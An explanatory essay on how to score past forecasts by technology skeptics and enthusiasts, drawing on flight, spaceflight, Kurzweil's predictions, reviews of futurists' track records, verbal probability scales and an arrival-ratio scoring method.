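# Scoring technology skeptics against technology enthusiasts: genomics, protein folding, fusion, nanotechnology, self-driving cars and AI

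## What skeptics and enthusiasts forecast, and why their records are disputed

Technology forecasters predict whether and when people will reach a technical goal. Governments, investors and researchers act on these forecasts, which often conflict. Some informed people expect a new technology within a few years while others expect it much later or never, as in the current debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Comparing their past forecasts with what happened gives some evidence about whom to believe next time.

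A skeptic is someone who forecast that nobody would reach a stated technical goal by a certain date, or ever, and an enthusiast is someone who forecast that people would reach such a goal by a certain date. Each label applies only to a particular forecast, because one person can make both kinds, sometimes about the same technology.

### Experts who said never, promoters who said soon

According to one account of the record, eminent experts keep declaring possible things impossible. The usual example is powered flight. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but the wing surface that supports it only fourfold. Because this favors small machines, he concluded that the first successful one would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker,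 and will carry nothing heavier than an insect." The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. Newcomb's scaling rule was correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can compensate by flying faster.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used Newcomb to illustrate what Clarke called a failure of nerve, in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the inescapable conclusion. Clarke's clearest case is a calculation published in 1941 by the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell, who found that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he assumed an extravagant flight path and an acceleration so low that the rocket would waste most of its fuel fighting gravity near the ground. Clarke put the correct figure at very roughly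 one ton, and the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard, among others, had published the right results years earlier.

Clarke used a separate term, failure of imagination, for forecasters who handle all the known facts correctly but do not allow that a vital fact may still be undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn what the heavenly bodies are made of. Astronomers later used the spectroscope to work out the composition of stars from their light. Clarke did not blame Comte for failing to imagine the instrument. A contemporary who had read Goddard could have corrected Campbell, but nobody in 1835 could have shown by calculation that Comte was wrong. Comte could have avoided the error only by writing "not by any method now known" instead of "never."

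In the opposing account, promoters keep promising things that arrive late or not at all. At the World Economic Forum in January 2004, Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, told a small audience, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News reported the remark and described three methods he had in mind. A sender might have to solve a puzzle that only a human could handle, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that would take too much computing power to repeat for millions of messages. The third method, which Gates thought the most promising, would let recipients charge strangers for unwanted mail.

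Aviation fits this account as well as the other one. Popular Science recalled in *No, Really, Where's My Flying Car?* (2013) that the fighter pilot and racing driver Eddie Rickenbacker wrote its first article on flying cars in July 1924, under the headline "Flying Autos in 20 Years." According to American Heritage, millions of Americans expected first the airplane and later the helicopter to become ordinary family transport. Clarke was another enthusiast who got a date wrong. He wrote in an article from around 1970 that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001, and that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, camera and keyboard for exchanging pictures and text. Such consoles did become common in homes, but decades later than he predicted.

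These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different questions. Clarke was criticizing people who denied that something could be done at all. Clarke's First Law, which says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, does not cover a scientist who says "not for thirty years." The complaint about promoters is that they get dates wrong. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post drawing on its writer's reading in the history of invention, suggests that educated opinion has greatly underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists have judged feasibility better and expected things too early. The writer offered this as an impression and wished for a systematic survey. Readers disagreed in the comments. One thought that most predictions fail whoever makes them, and that too much optimism is more common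 than too little. Another warned that people who study old predictions tend to pick the ones that were right or spectacularly wrong.

That warning applies to most of the popular evidence. People repeat the memorable blunders, and some of these have doubtful origins. A British Post Office engineer reportedly said that Britain had no need of the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. *Use It Better*, a Scientific American list of bad technology predictions, dates the remark to 1876. Clarke placed it at a parliamentary inquiry into Edison's electric light, a light Edison did not announce until 1878.

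### How the wording decides the verdict

Reviewers can disagree about whether even a well-documented forecast came true. Scientific American counted Gates's forecast that spam would be solved as a failure because spam later made up more than 90 percent of email. The blog post *Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008) had already reached the opposite conclusion, after Gmail caught 19,326 spam messages in thirty days, let none through and flagged nothing by mistake. Gates was wrong if "solved" means that people stop sending spam, but roughly right about the problem if it means that people with a good filter stop seeing it, though he was still wrong about the remedy and about which company would supply it.

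Much of the confusion comes from mixing up capability milestones, when someone first shows a technology working to a stated standard, with deployment milestones, when people are using it at a stated scale. The gap between them can be long. Manufacturers were selling electric motors in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s, an example that the newsletter Understanding AI takes from the economist Paul David. Owners had built their factories around a single shaft driven by a steam engine, and had to redesign them before a motor at each workstation paid off. A forecaster in 1885 who expected electric factories within ten years would have been right that the motor worked but would have underestimated by decades how long factories would take to adopt it.

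Skeptics can also move from one kind of milestone to the other. By Clarke's account, when Newcomb heard of the Wrights' success, he conceded that flying machines might be marginally possible but denied that they could ever carry a passenger as well as a pilot. A few years later another astronomer, William Pickering, granted that an airplane might cross the Atlantic with one or two people aboard, but forecast that the expense would limit such trips to the very rich. The Wrights' flights could not refute that forecast, because it was about deployment.

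A "no earlier than" forecast claims that an event will not happen before a given time, without claiming when it will. The New York Times published an extreme one in 1903, 69 days before the first flight, as Funnell recounted in *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years* (2025). Forecasters often leave the limit vague, which makes the forecast hard to judge. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that nobody would build an accurate 3,000-mile rocket "for a very long period of time to come." The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957. Twelve years is long for defense planning but short in the history of technology, and it is unclear which standard Bush meant.

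A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens. Newcomb, for example, forecast that people might hope for a machine that could carry a man if they had a metal so light and rigid that a sheet twenty meters square and a millimeter thick would be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. He treated such a material, or some new force, as a requirement, so the Wrights refuted the forecast by flying without either. More often the condition is money. If an engineer promises a reactor in fifteen years provided the government pays for it, and the government does not pay, the forecast remains untested.

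Other forecasts are unresolved because their date has not come or their event has not yet happened. Clarke wrote around 1970 that contact with intelligent extraterrestrials might come tomorrow or take a thousand years, but would come one day, a forecast that no amount of waiting can show to be false.

### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters also differ in where they look for evidence. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) distinguished information about the particular case from information about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the first kind includes the plot and the author's reputation, and the second includes the sales of other novels. The similar cases are called the reference class, and the base rate is how often a given outcome occurred among them.

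Kahneman learned the difference from his own failure. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, with a couple of chapters written, he asked each member to estimate privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average. Fox already knew this when he gave his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's.

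The book took eight more years, so the arrival ratio, meaning the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, was about 4. Kahneman and Tversky called the team's way of estimating the inside view, because it started from the plan and the work done so far. Fox's answer, which treated the project as one of a class, was the outside view. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman called the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke that proves nothing by itself. He argued for the outside view because a plan can fail in many ways, each too unlikely to be worth planning for, and the record of similar projects reflects all of them. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking* (2007), he said that people resist taking the outside view because it requires them to set aside what they know about their own case.

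The outside view usually lengthens a schedule, but for a new technology it can support either skeptics or enthusiasts. Newcomb rejected the argument that because the nineteenth century had produced many wonders, the twentieth would produce the airship. He instead compared flight with goals that people had long sought and never reached, such as squaring the circle, which mathematicians had by then proved impossible. Both sides were reasoning from a reference class, and it is hard to decide which class to use. Flight was a reversal, a case in which the prevailing expectation about timing, slow or fast, proved badly wrong.

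Forecasters also get dates from trend extrapolation, which means extending a measured rate of change into the future. Clarke relied on a loose version in his article. He wrote that the pace of technology was doubling every ten years, so 2001 was really as far away as the 1890s.

### Why "not soon" is usually right

Most technologies under discussion do not arrive in any given year, so skeptics can have a high success rate without showing any insight. Meteorologists faced the same problem in 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of a tornado forecasting experiment. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructed the totals and found that Finley had been right 96.6 percent of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a person who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

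| | Finley's forecasts | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of 2,803 | 2,708 (96.6%) | 2,752 (98.2%) |
| Tornado occasions forecast, out of 51 | 28 | 0 |
| False alarms | 72 | 0 |

The constant forecast is more accurate, but it is useless to anyone who wants to know when to take shelter. Finley's record also shows that enthusiasts can be wrong in most of their forecasts and still know something about what is coming. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were false alarms. But tornadoes occurred on 28 percent of the occasions for which he forecast them, about fifteen times the base rate of less than 2 percent.

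Skeptics who forecast "not soon" have an advantage that shrinks as the forecast period lengthens. If a technology has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, "not this year" is right 95 percent of the time, "not within ten years" about 60 percent, and "not within twenty years" about 36 percent. If the technology arrives in the twentieth year, a skeptic who said "not this year" every January was right nineteen times out of twenty and an enthusiast who said "this year" every January was right once, even if neither knew anything about when it would arrive.

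Scott Alexander made the same point on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022. He invented a futurist who answers every announcement by saying that nothing will change. The futurist has the best accuracy scores in the profession, but a rock carved with the same message could do the job. Alexander worried more about several experts behaving this way. A reader who is 99.9 percent sure that an invention will not matter may become 99.999 percent sure after hearing several experts agree. If the experts were only relying on the same rule of thumb, their agreement added no evidence, and the reader should have stayed at 99.9 percent.

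### What people forecast in the six fields

When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, enthusiasts forecast a complete human sequence within fifteen years and then a transformation of medicine, while skeptics doubted the schedule, the medical benefits or both. Protein researchers disagreed about whether computers would soon predict the three-dimensional shape of a folded chain of amino acids or would need decades to do it. Since the 1950s, enthusiasts for nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, have forecast electricity from it within a few decades, and skeptics have said that a practical power plant would take longer, if it ever came. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler forecast machines that could assemble objects molecule by molecule, and the chemist Richard Smalley later argued that such machines could not work. In the 2010s carmakers and technology companies forecast cars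 that would need no human driver by around 2020, while skeptics expected to wait decades. In AI, Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 2025 Understanding AI described a dispute between Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* report, who expected human-level systems soon, and the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who expected AI agents to need a decade of work.

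## Drawing a fair sample of old forecasts

People have made far more forecasts about these six fields than anyone could score, so a reviewer has to choose a sample. How the reviewer chooses it can determine in advance whether the skeptics or the enthusiasts score better.

### Lists that decide the result

A list of famous blunders contains only errors, so readers can't use it to estimate how often forecasters are wrong. It also favors errors by skeptics. Newcomb's article on airships became famous because the Wrights flew two years later, but people have little reason to remember a skeptic who turned out to be right. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler forecast that people would colonize the ocean long before 2000, according to Dan Luu, a software engineer who audited the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022. Anyone who predicted otherwise was right, but no later event made that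 forecast famous.

Lists of loud promises have the opposite bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. In early September 2026 it held eleven, five of which had verdicts. Of those five, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. One in five is a poor estimate of enthusiasts' general accuracy, because the site chose these claims for their loudness, and extreme claims tend to be louder than moderate ones. Early totals also consist mostly of forecasts with short deadlines, because those get their verdicts first. Yann LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is a decade away, which is also on the list, will stay open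 for years.

Forecasters who grade themselves usually do well. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Ray Kurzweil (2010) gave himself 86 percent. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, the futurist Andy Hines counted 66 percent of his own forecasts from the 1990s as correct and another 22 percent as essentially correct. He added that Ed Cornish, a former president of the World Future Society, had reported about 67 percent for a similar exercise. Some futurists get such results by choosing which predictions to count. Luu points out that a person who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent right still has 20 successes to advertise. A forecaster who counts every prediction can also reach a high score by interpreting vague wording generously.

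### Fixing the sample before looking at outcomes

A reviewer can prevent much of this by choosing the source and the period before checking any outcomes. The source could be a single book, or one magazine's articles on fusion over twenty years. The reviewer then collects every claim in it that has a date, including the dull ones, and notes what was left out and why. The notes should also name who chose each claim and who judged it, because a forecaster and a rival often read the same sentence differently.

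The published collections follow these rules in part. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched works published between 1990 and 2000 for forecasts about the year 2020. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted thinkers who had not become famous for being right. He remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, looked it up and took the three names he found: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He commissioned the firm Arb Research to score only their nonfiction. Choosing the writers this way removes most of the hindsight, though perhaps not all, since readers may be kinder to science fiction that has aged well.

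Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. When everyone on it did badly, Luu added several people remembered as good predictors, for contrast, and warned that this second group was open to bias.

Reviewers must also decide what counts as one forecast. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first statement was false and the second true, so he gets one success out of two if they are scored separately and none if they are scored as one forecast. Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, while Stuart Armstrong graded 172 in *Assessing Kurzweil: The Results* (2013).

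A forecaster can spare reviewers some of this work by publishing a numbered or dated list of predictions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did so a year before he began grading himself in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (2019).

### What the published collections found

The simplest sample comes from one book. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the century ended. Richard Albright later had eight experts rate every item on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What?". *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The experts gave their highest ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication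 and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of their lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser took this to mean that they expected about that share of the list to come true. He found support for this reading in their second list, of 25 less likely innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five." That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so they must have given anything more likely a probability above 83 percent. On that reading they were badly overconfident. But nobody polled other experts about the same hundred items in 1967, so it is hard to know whether 45 percent was a good result for the time.

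Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher rate. They extracted 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel, and had ten senior Army scientists judge them. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true and 0 means not true at all. They removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that a weapon might be available if research went well became a statement that it would be available. This made the forecasts easier to fail. But a forecast passed if anyone in any country had demonstrated a qualified prototype, offered the system for sale or put it into experimental use. These capability milestones are usually easier to reach than widespread use.

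Another review, by Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins (2013), found a far lower success rate. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 percent of longer-range ones. Much of the difference probably comes from how the reviews defined success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the forecast wait on either side of the forecast year, which means an arrival ratio between 0.7 and 1.3. If someone forecast in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and engineers built it in 2005, the arrival ratio would be 0.4. The forecast would fail Fye and colleagues' test but pass the Army test.

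In both long-range collections, forecasts about information technologies were more accurate than those about other fields. Albright found that about 80 percent of the 1967 forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. In the Army sample, forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

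For the science-fiction writers, Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of their nonfiction, and hired contractors to help score the predictions. Among predictions looking at least thirty years ahead, Karnofsky reported that 44 percent of Asimov's came true, 47 percent of Clarke's and 32 percent of Heinlein's. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted phone screens on which people could study documents and read passages from books, but he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judged the three writers neither great nor terrible at prediction.

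Luu graded futurists on what they had literally written and got much lower numbers. Only three people on the Wikipedia list had made enough precise predictions to be given a percentage score: Kurzweil got 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others were too vague or had looked too far ahead. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrong that people would therefore have a huge number of them at home by 2005.

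### Kurzweil's 86 percent

Kurzweil graded all 147 of the predictions he had identified for 2009, so his score did not come from leaving out his failures. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He complained that his critics were the selective ones, and fairly objected to one commentator who had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest.

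His grading is harder to defend. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and marked this correct partly because people carried music players and phones in their pockets. He marked "most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct by counting cameras and MP3 players as portable computers. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objected to a similarly loose reading of his forecast that computers would disappear as distinct objects by 2010, arguing that if smartphones satisfied it, the computer had already disappeared when Kurzweil was talking about it in 2005.

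Kurzweil counted forecasts as "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a few years of the deadline. His 1999 book predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and in 2010 IBM was planning to start one in 2012. Kurzweil argued that his critics had expected such things decades later or never, so an error of a few years left his view closer to the truth than theirs. That is a reasonable argument about who had the better picture of the future, but a poor reason to record a late arrival as a hit. Counting from 1999, the arrival ratio would be 1.3 (13 years instead of 10), which shows that the forecast missed, but not by much.

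Outside assessors were less generous. In Armstrong's assessment of the 2009 predictions, volunteers judged roughly a third true and a third false, with the rest in between. In a later round on 105 predictions for 2019 from the same book, 52 percent of the ratings were flatly "false", as Karnofsky noted, and about 12 percent were "true". Luu's 7 percent (4 right out of 59) comes from Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which draws on several books and covers several deadlines. Luu observed that the correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants.

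For ten-year forecasts, then, Kurzweil's record looks closer to one-third or one-half right than to 86 percent, and it gets worse at twenty years.

| Forecasts, and who reported the result | How the reviewer chose them | Number | Judge | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener (Muehlhauser) | Every item in one list | 100 | Eight experts | About 45% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein (Karnofsky) | Claims found in a third of their nonfiction | 458 | Arb and contractors | 44%, 47%, 32% |
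| Military technology in 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | Specific claims in five sources | 81 | Ten Army scientists | 76% (average score) |
| Kurzweil on 2009 (Kurzweil) | All claims for 2009 in one book | 147 | Himself | 86% |
| Kurzweil on 2009 (Armstrong) | The same book, split differently | 172 | Armstrong and volunteers | About a third |
| Kurzweil, several dates (Luu) | Wikipedia's list | 59 | Luu | 7% |

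### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concluded that past futurists had done fine, while Luu concluded that they had done badly. The two disagree partly because they looked at different people; Kurzweil is the only forecaster both discuss. But Luu also examined Arb's scoring and objected to how Karnofsky had used it.

One objection is that Karnofsky's hit rates leave out near misses. Arb grouped these with ambiguous predictions in a middle category, which Karnofsky excluded. Luu would exclude only the ambiguous predictions and count near misses as misses. The last column below counts the whole middle category as misses, which is harsher than Luu's rule.

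| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Lowest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Near misses therefore account for at most nine percentage points. What counts as a forecast probably matters more. Arb credited Asimov with a correct prediction for a passage that asks whether computers might make professional sports less interesting. Luu would have excluded it because a question cannot turn out false. Luu would also have excluded statements that something "may well" happen, for the same reason. Arb also gave credit for predicting that a visible trend, such as concern about pollution, would grow. Removing such items could lower the writers' rates considerably, though Luu did not rescore the whole set.

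Scores also depend heavily on how strictly the grader reads the wording. Luu graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004 and gave him 4.5 out of 9 for what he had literally written. Luu would have given him 7 or 8 by crediting predictions that got the direction right, as admirers of futurists often do.

Different judges add more variation. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model use Arb's rules to extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model found ten of Arb's fourteen predictions and gave seven of them the same score as Arb did. Its scores were generally harsher. One article is a small test, but it suggests that a second careful reader would change a fair number of Arb's verdicts.

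Luu's arithmetic is also questionable. Volunteers rated Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and 12 percent of all their ratings were "true". Luu rejected that figure because the volunteers had skipped some questions, and instead averaged the ratings for each prediction. Only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". But most of the volunteers had rated all 105 predictions, so the pooled figure is less arbitrary than Luu suggests. Averaging also pulls scores at both ends toward the middle. Only 32 of the 105 averages rounded to "false", although more than half of all the ratings were "false".

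Karnofsky was answering people who dismiss forecasts about advanced AI because they think long-range forecasting is hopeless. The forecasters got nearly half of some fairly surprising predictions right, which is useful evidence against that view. Luu wanted to know which methods produce reliable predictions, and accused Karnofsky of rounding up to suit his argument. Luu has the stronger case on dates. Most of the predictions Arb collected had no clear date, so the scorers assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 had a definite date, concerned technology itself and seemed difficult at the time. Of those 25, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 fell in between. That is too few to establish how good the forecasters were at timing.

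### Which way the errors run

Most of the wrong forecasts in these collections that gave a date set it too early. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. The physicist Gerard O'Neill had noticed that earlier futurists underestimated how fast spaceflight would develop. He seems to have overcorrected when he forecast in 1981 that there would be many space colonies by about 2010. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Luu found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029, thirteen years away.

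The method of scoring exaggerates this pattern. A reviewer who checks in 2000 whether something happened "by 2000" can catch a forecast that was too early, but will count the forecast as a hit even if the technology arrived in 1975. Technologies that nobody forecast are left out. Kott and Perconti thought this omission a more serious weakness of their study than the subjectivity of the judges, because an army may suffer as much from failing to foresee a weapon as from waiting for one that never comes. The collections therefore support the claim that enthusiasts tend to be early, but they cannot show how often other people expected the same technologies too late.

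To measure that, a reviewer would need skeptical forecasts, and the samples contain few. Books about the future mostly list things that will happen, and reviewers mostly score those lists. Kahn and Wiener also named ten radical possibilities that they did not believe would occur by 2000, if ever, but Muehlhauser's evaluation covers only their hundred likely innovations. Some skeptical forecasts are mixed in with the hopeful ones and not labeled. Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, which is partly a forecast that no astronaut would get there, and Heinlein earned credit for saying that nobody would invent time travel. Because nobody has separated the two kinds, an overall hit rate of 45 percent may combine a higher rate for one side with a lower rate for the other.

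Two smaller records contain more forecasts that something would not happen. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study of mental health care in which forecasters expected nine developments to occur within thirty years and nine not to, and were right about 13 of the 18. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled public bets, which Luu attributes to his habit of betting against people who make unrealistic claims. The record shows that Caplan is good at choosing which claims to oppose, but not whether he would recognize a real breakthrough in advance, since he rarely bets on one. Luu also looked informally at pessimists such as Paul Ehrlich, who forecast mass famine in the 1970s, and found them no more accurate than optimists. However, Ehrlich was forecasting a catastrophe, which is different from forecasting that a technology will not arrive.

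A better sample would pair the two sides on the same technology and the same date. The Army collection contains at least two such pairs by accident. Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst, forecast that neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns would be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. Two other sources forecast an airborne laser able to destroy an enemy aircraft, and one of them, the novel, also forecast an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship. Kott and Perconti declined to compare their forecasters, partly because they had removed O'Hanlon's long discussions of uncertainty. The laser forecasts also aren't exact opposites, since a truck carrying a laser that could only shoot down small drones would have proved both wrong.

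## Turning statements into claims and scoring them

To score a forecast, a reviewer has to turn it into a claim that events could prove wrong. Skeptics' forecasts usually need more work than enthusiasts', because "it won't work" can mean several things.

### Five things a skeptic may mean

| What the skeptic means | Example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Comte: astronomers will never learn what the heavenly bodies are made of | Anyone does it, at any time and by any method |
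| Not by a date | O'Hanlon: no laser weapons on ground or air platforms by 2020 | Someone does it by the date |
| Not by this method | Newcomb: no man-carrying flying machine without a new material or force | Someone does it by that method |
| Not worth the cost | Pickering: only the very rich will fly across the Atlantic | Ordinary people buy it |
| Not useful once built | The British engineer who reportedly preferred messenger boys to telephones | People who can get it come to depend on it |

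Only the first three are forecasts about the arrival of a technical capability. Claims about cost and usefulness concern deployment, so a reviewer should score them against a deployment milestone and leave them out of any count of who was right about capability. A skeptic who rules out one method has made no claim about the others. If engineers reach the goal another way, their success doesn't refute the skeptic's claim, although anyone who took that claim as a reason to stop expecting the technology was misled.

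When a statement could belong in two rows, it helps to ask what evidence would have made the skeptic admit a mistake. Campbell's figure of a million tons of rocket for each pound carried to the Moon was in practice a claim that rockets could not do the job. It looks like a complaint about cost, but nobody could have built such a rocket at any price.

Some skeptics make two claims at once, as Pickering did about the feasibility and cost of Atlantic flights. Each claim needs its own row, because either could have come true without the other.

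### Fixing the claim before checking the outcome

The reviewer copies the original words, then writes down the threshold (what would count as reaching the goal), the date and any condition. The reviewer has to do this before looking up the outcome, because someone who knows the outcome can nearly always interpret vague words to fit it.

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of old forecasts that people can and can't judge. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be judged because it gives a quantity, a level and a year. A 1964 forecast said that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Vagueness can protect skeptics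 too. A 1983 forecast said that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" before 2000, but someone could have called any number of such farms insignificant.

Muehlhauser points out that reviewers can judge a vague forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. A reviewer can therefore write down the strictest and loosest readings that a contemporary would have accepted, and check both. If both give the same verdict, the reviewer records it. Otherwise, the reviewer marks the forecast as disputed, a label close to the "hemming and hawing" category that Brooks uses in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

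A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to score. Someone forecast in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers later found two sources for the number of such cities, but neither gave a figure for 2000.

Dates need rules as well:

- "Within twenty years" counts from the year in which the forecaster said it.
- If the forecaster gave a range, the last year decides the verdict and the midpoint goes into the arrival ratio.
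- "Soon" and "for a very long time" are not dates. The reviewer should leave the date blank, because filling in a typical figure would credit the forecaster with a number that the forecaster never gave.

A condition attached to a claim needs its own threshold. If an engineer's promise depends on a budget, the reviewer has to decide in advance how much of that budget would have been enough. Otherwise even a tiny shortfall can excuse the failure.

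These rules reduce the reviewer's freedom without removing it. When Spicer ran the same newspaper article by Asimov through the same AI model several times, the model extracted between 12 and 17 predictions each time.

### What to do with "comfortable predicting"

Most old forecasts come without a probability. When the geneticist Maynard Olson said in 1998 that he was "comfortable predicting" serious gaps in a company's planned human genome sequence, he might have meant 75 percent or 99 percent.

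Psychologists have long asked people to put numbers on such phrases. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a synthesis of 20 studies found that groups of people broadly agree about most of the 52 expressions covered, with "possible" a notable exception. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) averages several studies and gets 92 percent for "almost certain," 85 percent for "very likely," 21 percent for "not likely" and 8 percent for "almost impossible." A review of medical terms, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, gives almost the same average for "very likely," 84 percent.

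Individuals vary widely around the averages, and the meaning also depends on the subject. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less, and one of them put it at 8 slopes in 100, possibly because some forecasters regard even a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche as high.

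Several organizations have published scales that tie words to numbers, but their ranges differ slightly. In the scales that *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares, "very likely" means 90 to 95 percent for the European Food Safety Authority and 90 to 100 percent for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested ways of presenting the scale that American intelligence agencies use, and noted that people often ignore such guidelines. A scientist talking to reporters in 1975 had no scale to follow.

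Muehlhauser mentions a proposal to infer probabilities from forecasters' language, but would want more extensive validation before relying on it. Spicer goes further and calls it inappropriate to apply objective measures such as the Brier score to old predictions of this kind. That seems right for any headline result. The safest course is to keep the forecaster's original words. If a calculation needs a number, the reviewer can try both a low and a high value, such as 75 and 99 percent for "comfortable predicting," and rely only on conclusions that hold for both.

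### The six-column table

The tables for all six fields have the same columns. These rows use forecasts from earlier sections, plus one by Brooks about Mars.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Outcome | Arrival ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comte | 1835 | Nobody will ever learn what the stars are made of | Astronomers did so in the 1860s | 0 | Wrong, too late |
| Rickenbacker | 1924 | Flying cars within 20 years | Not in ordinary use by 2026 | Above 5 | Wrong, too early |
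| Bush | 1945 | No accurate 3,000-mile rocket "for a very long period" | Soviet missile in 1957 | None | Disputed |
| Kahneman's team | 1970s | A finished draft in 1.5 to 2.5 years | Took 8 years | About 4 | Wrong, too early |
| Brooks | 2018 | No people using cargo on Mars before 2032 | None by late 2026 | Above 0.6 | Open |

As a formula, the arrival ratio is:

(year of arrival − year of forecast) ÷ (forecast year − year of forecast)

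If the event has not happened, the time elapsed so far gives a minimum for the ratio. One forecast put flying cars 20 years away, and 102 years have passed, so its ratio is already above 5. "Never" counts as an infinite wait, so the ratio is zero if the event happens. A "no earlier than" forecast was wrong if the ratio is below 1 and held if it is 1 or more. A high ratio is not an error for these forecasts, because the forecaster set no upper limit.

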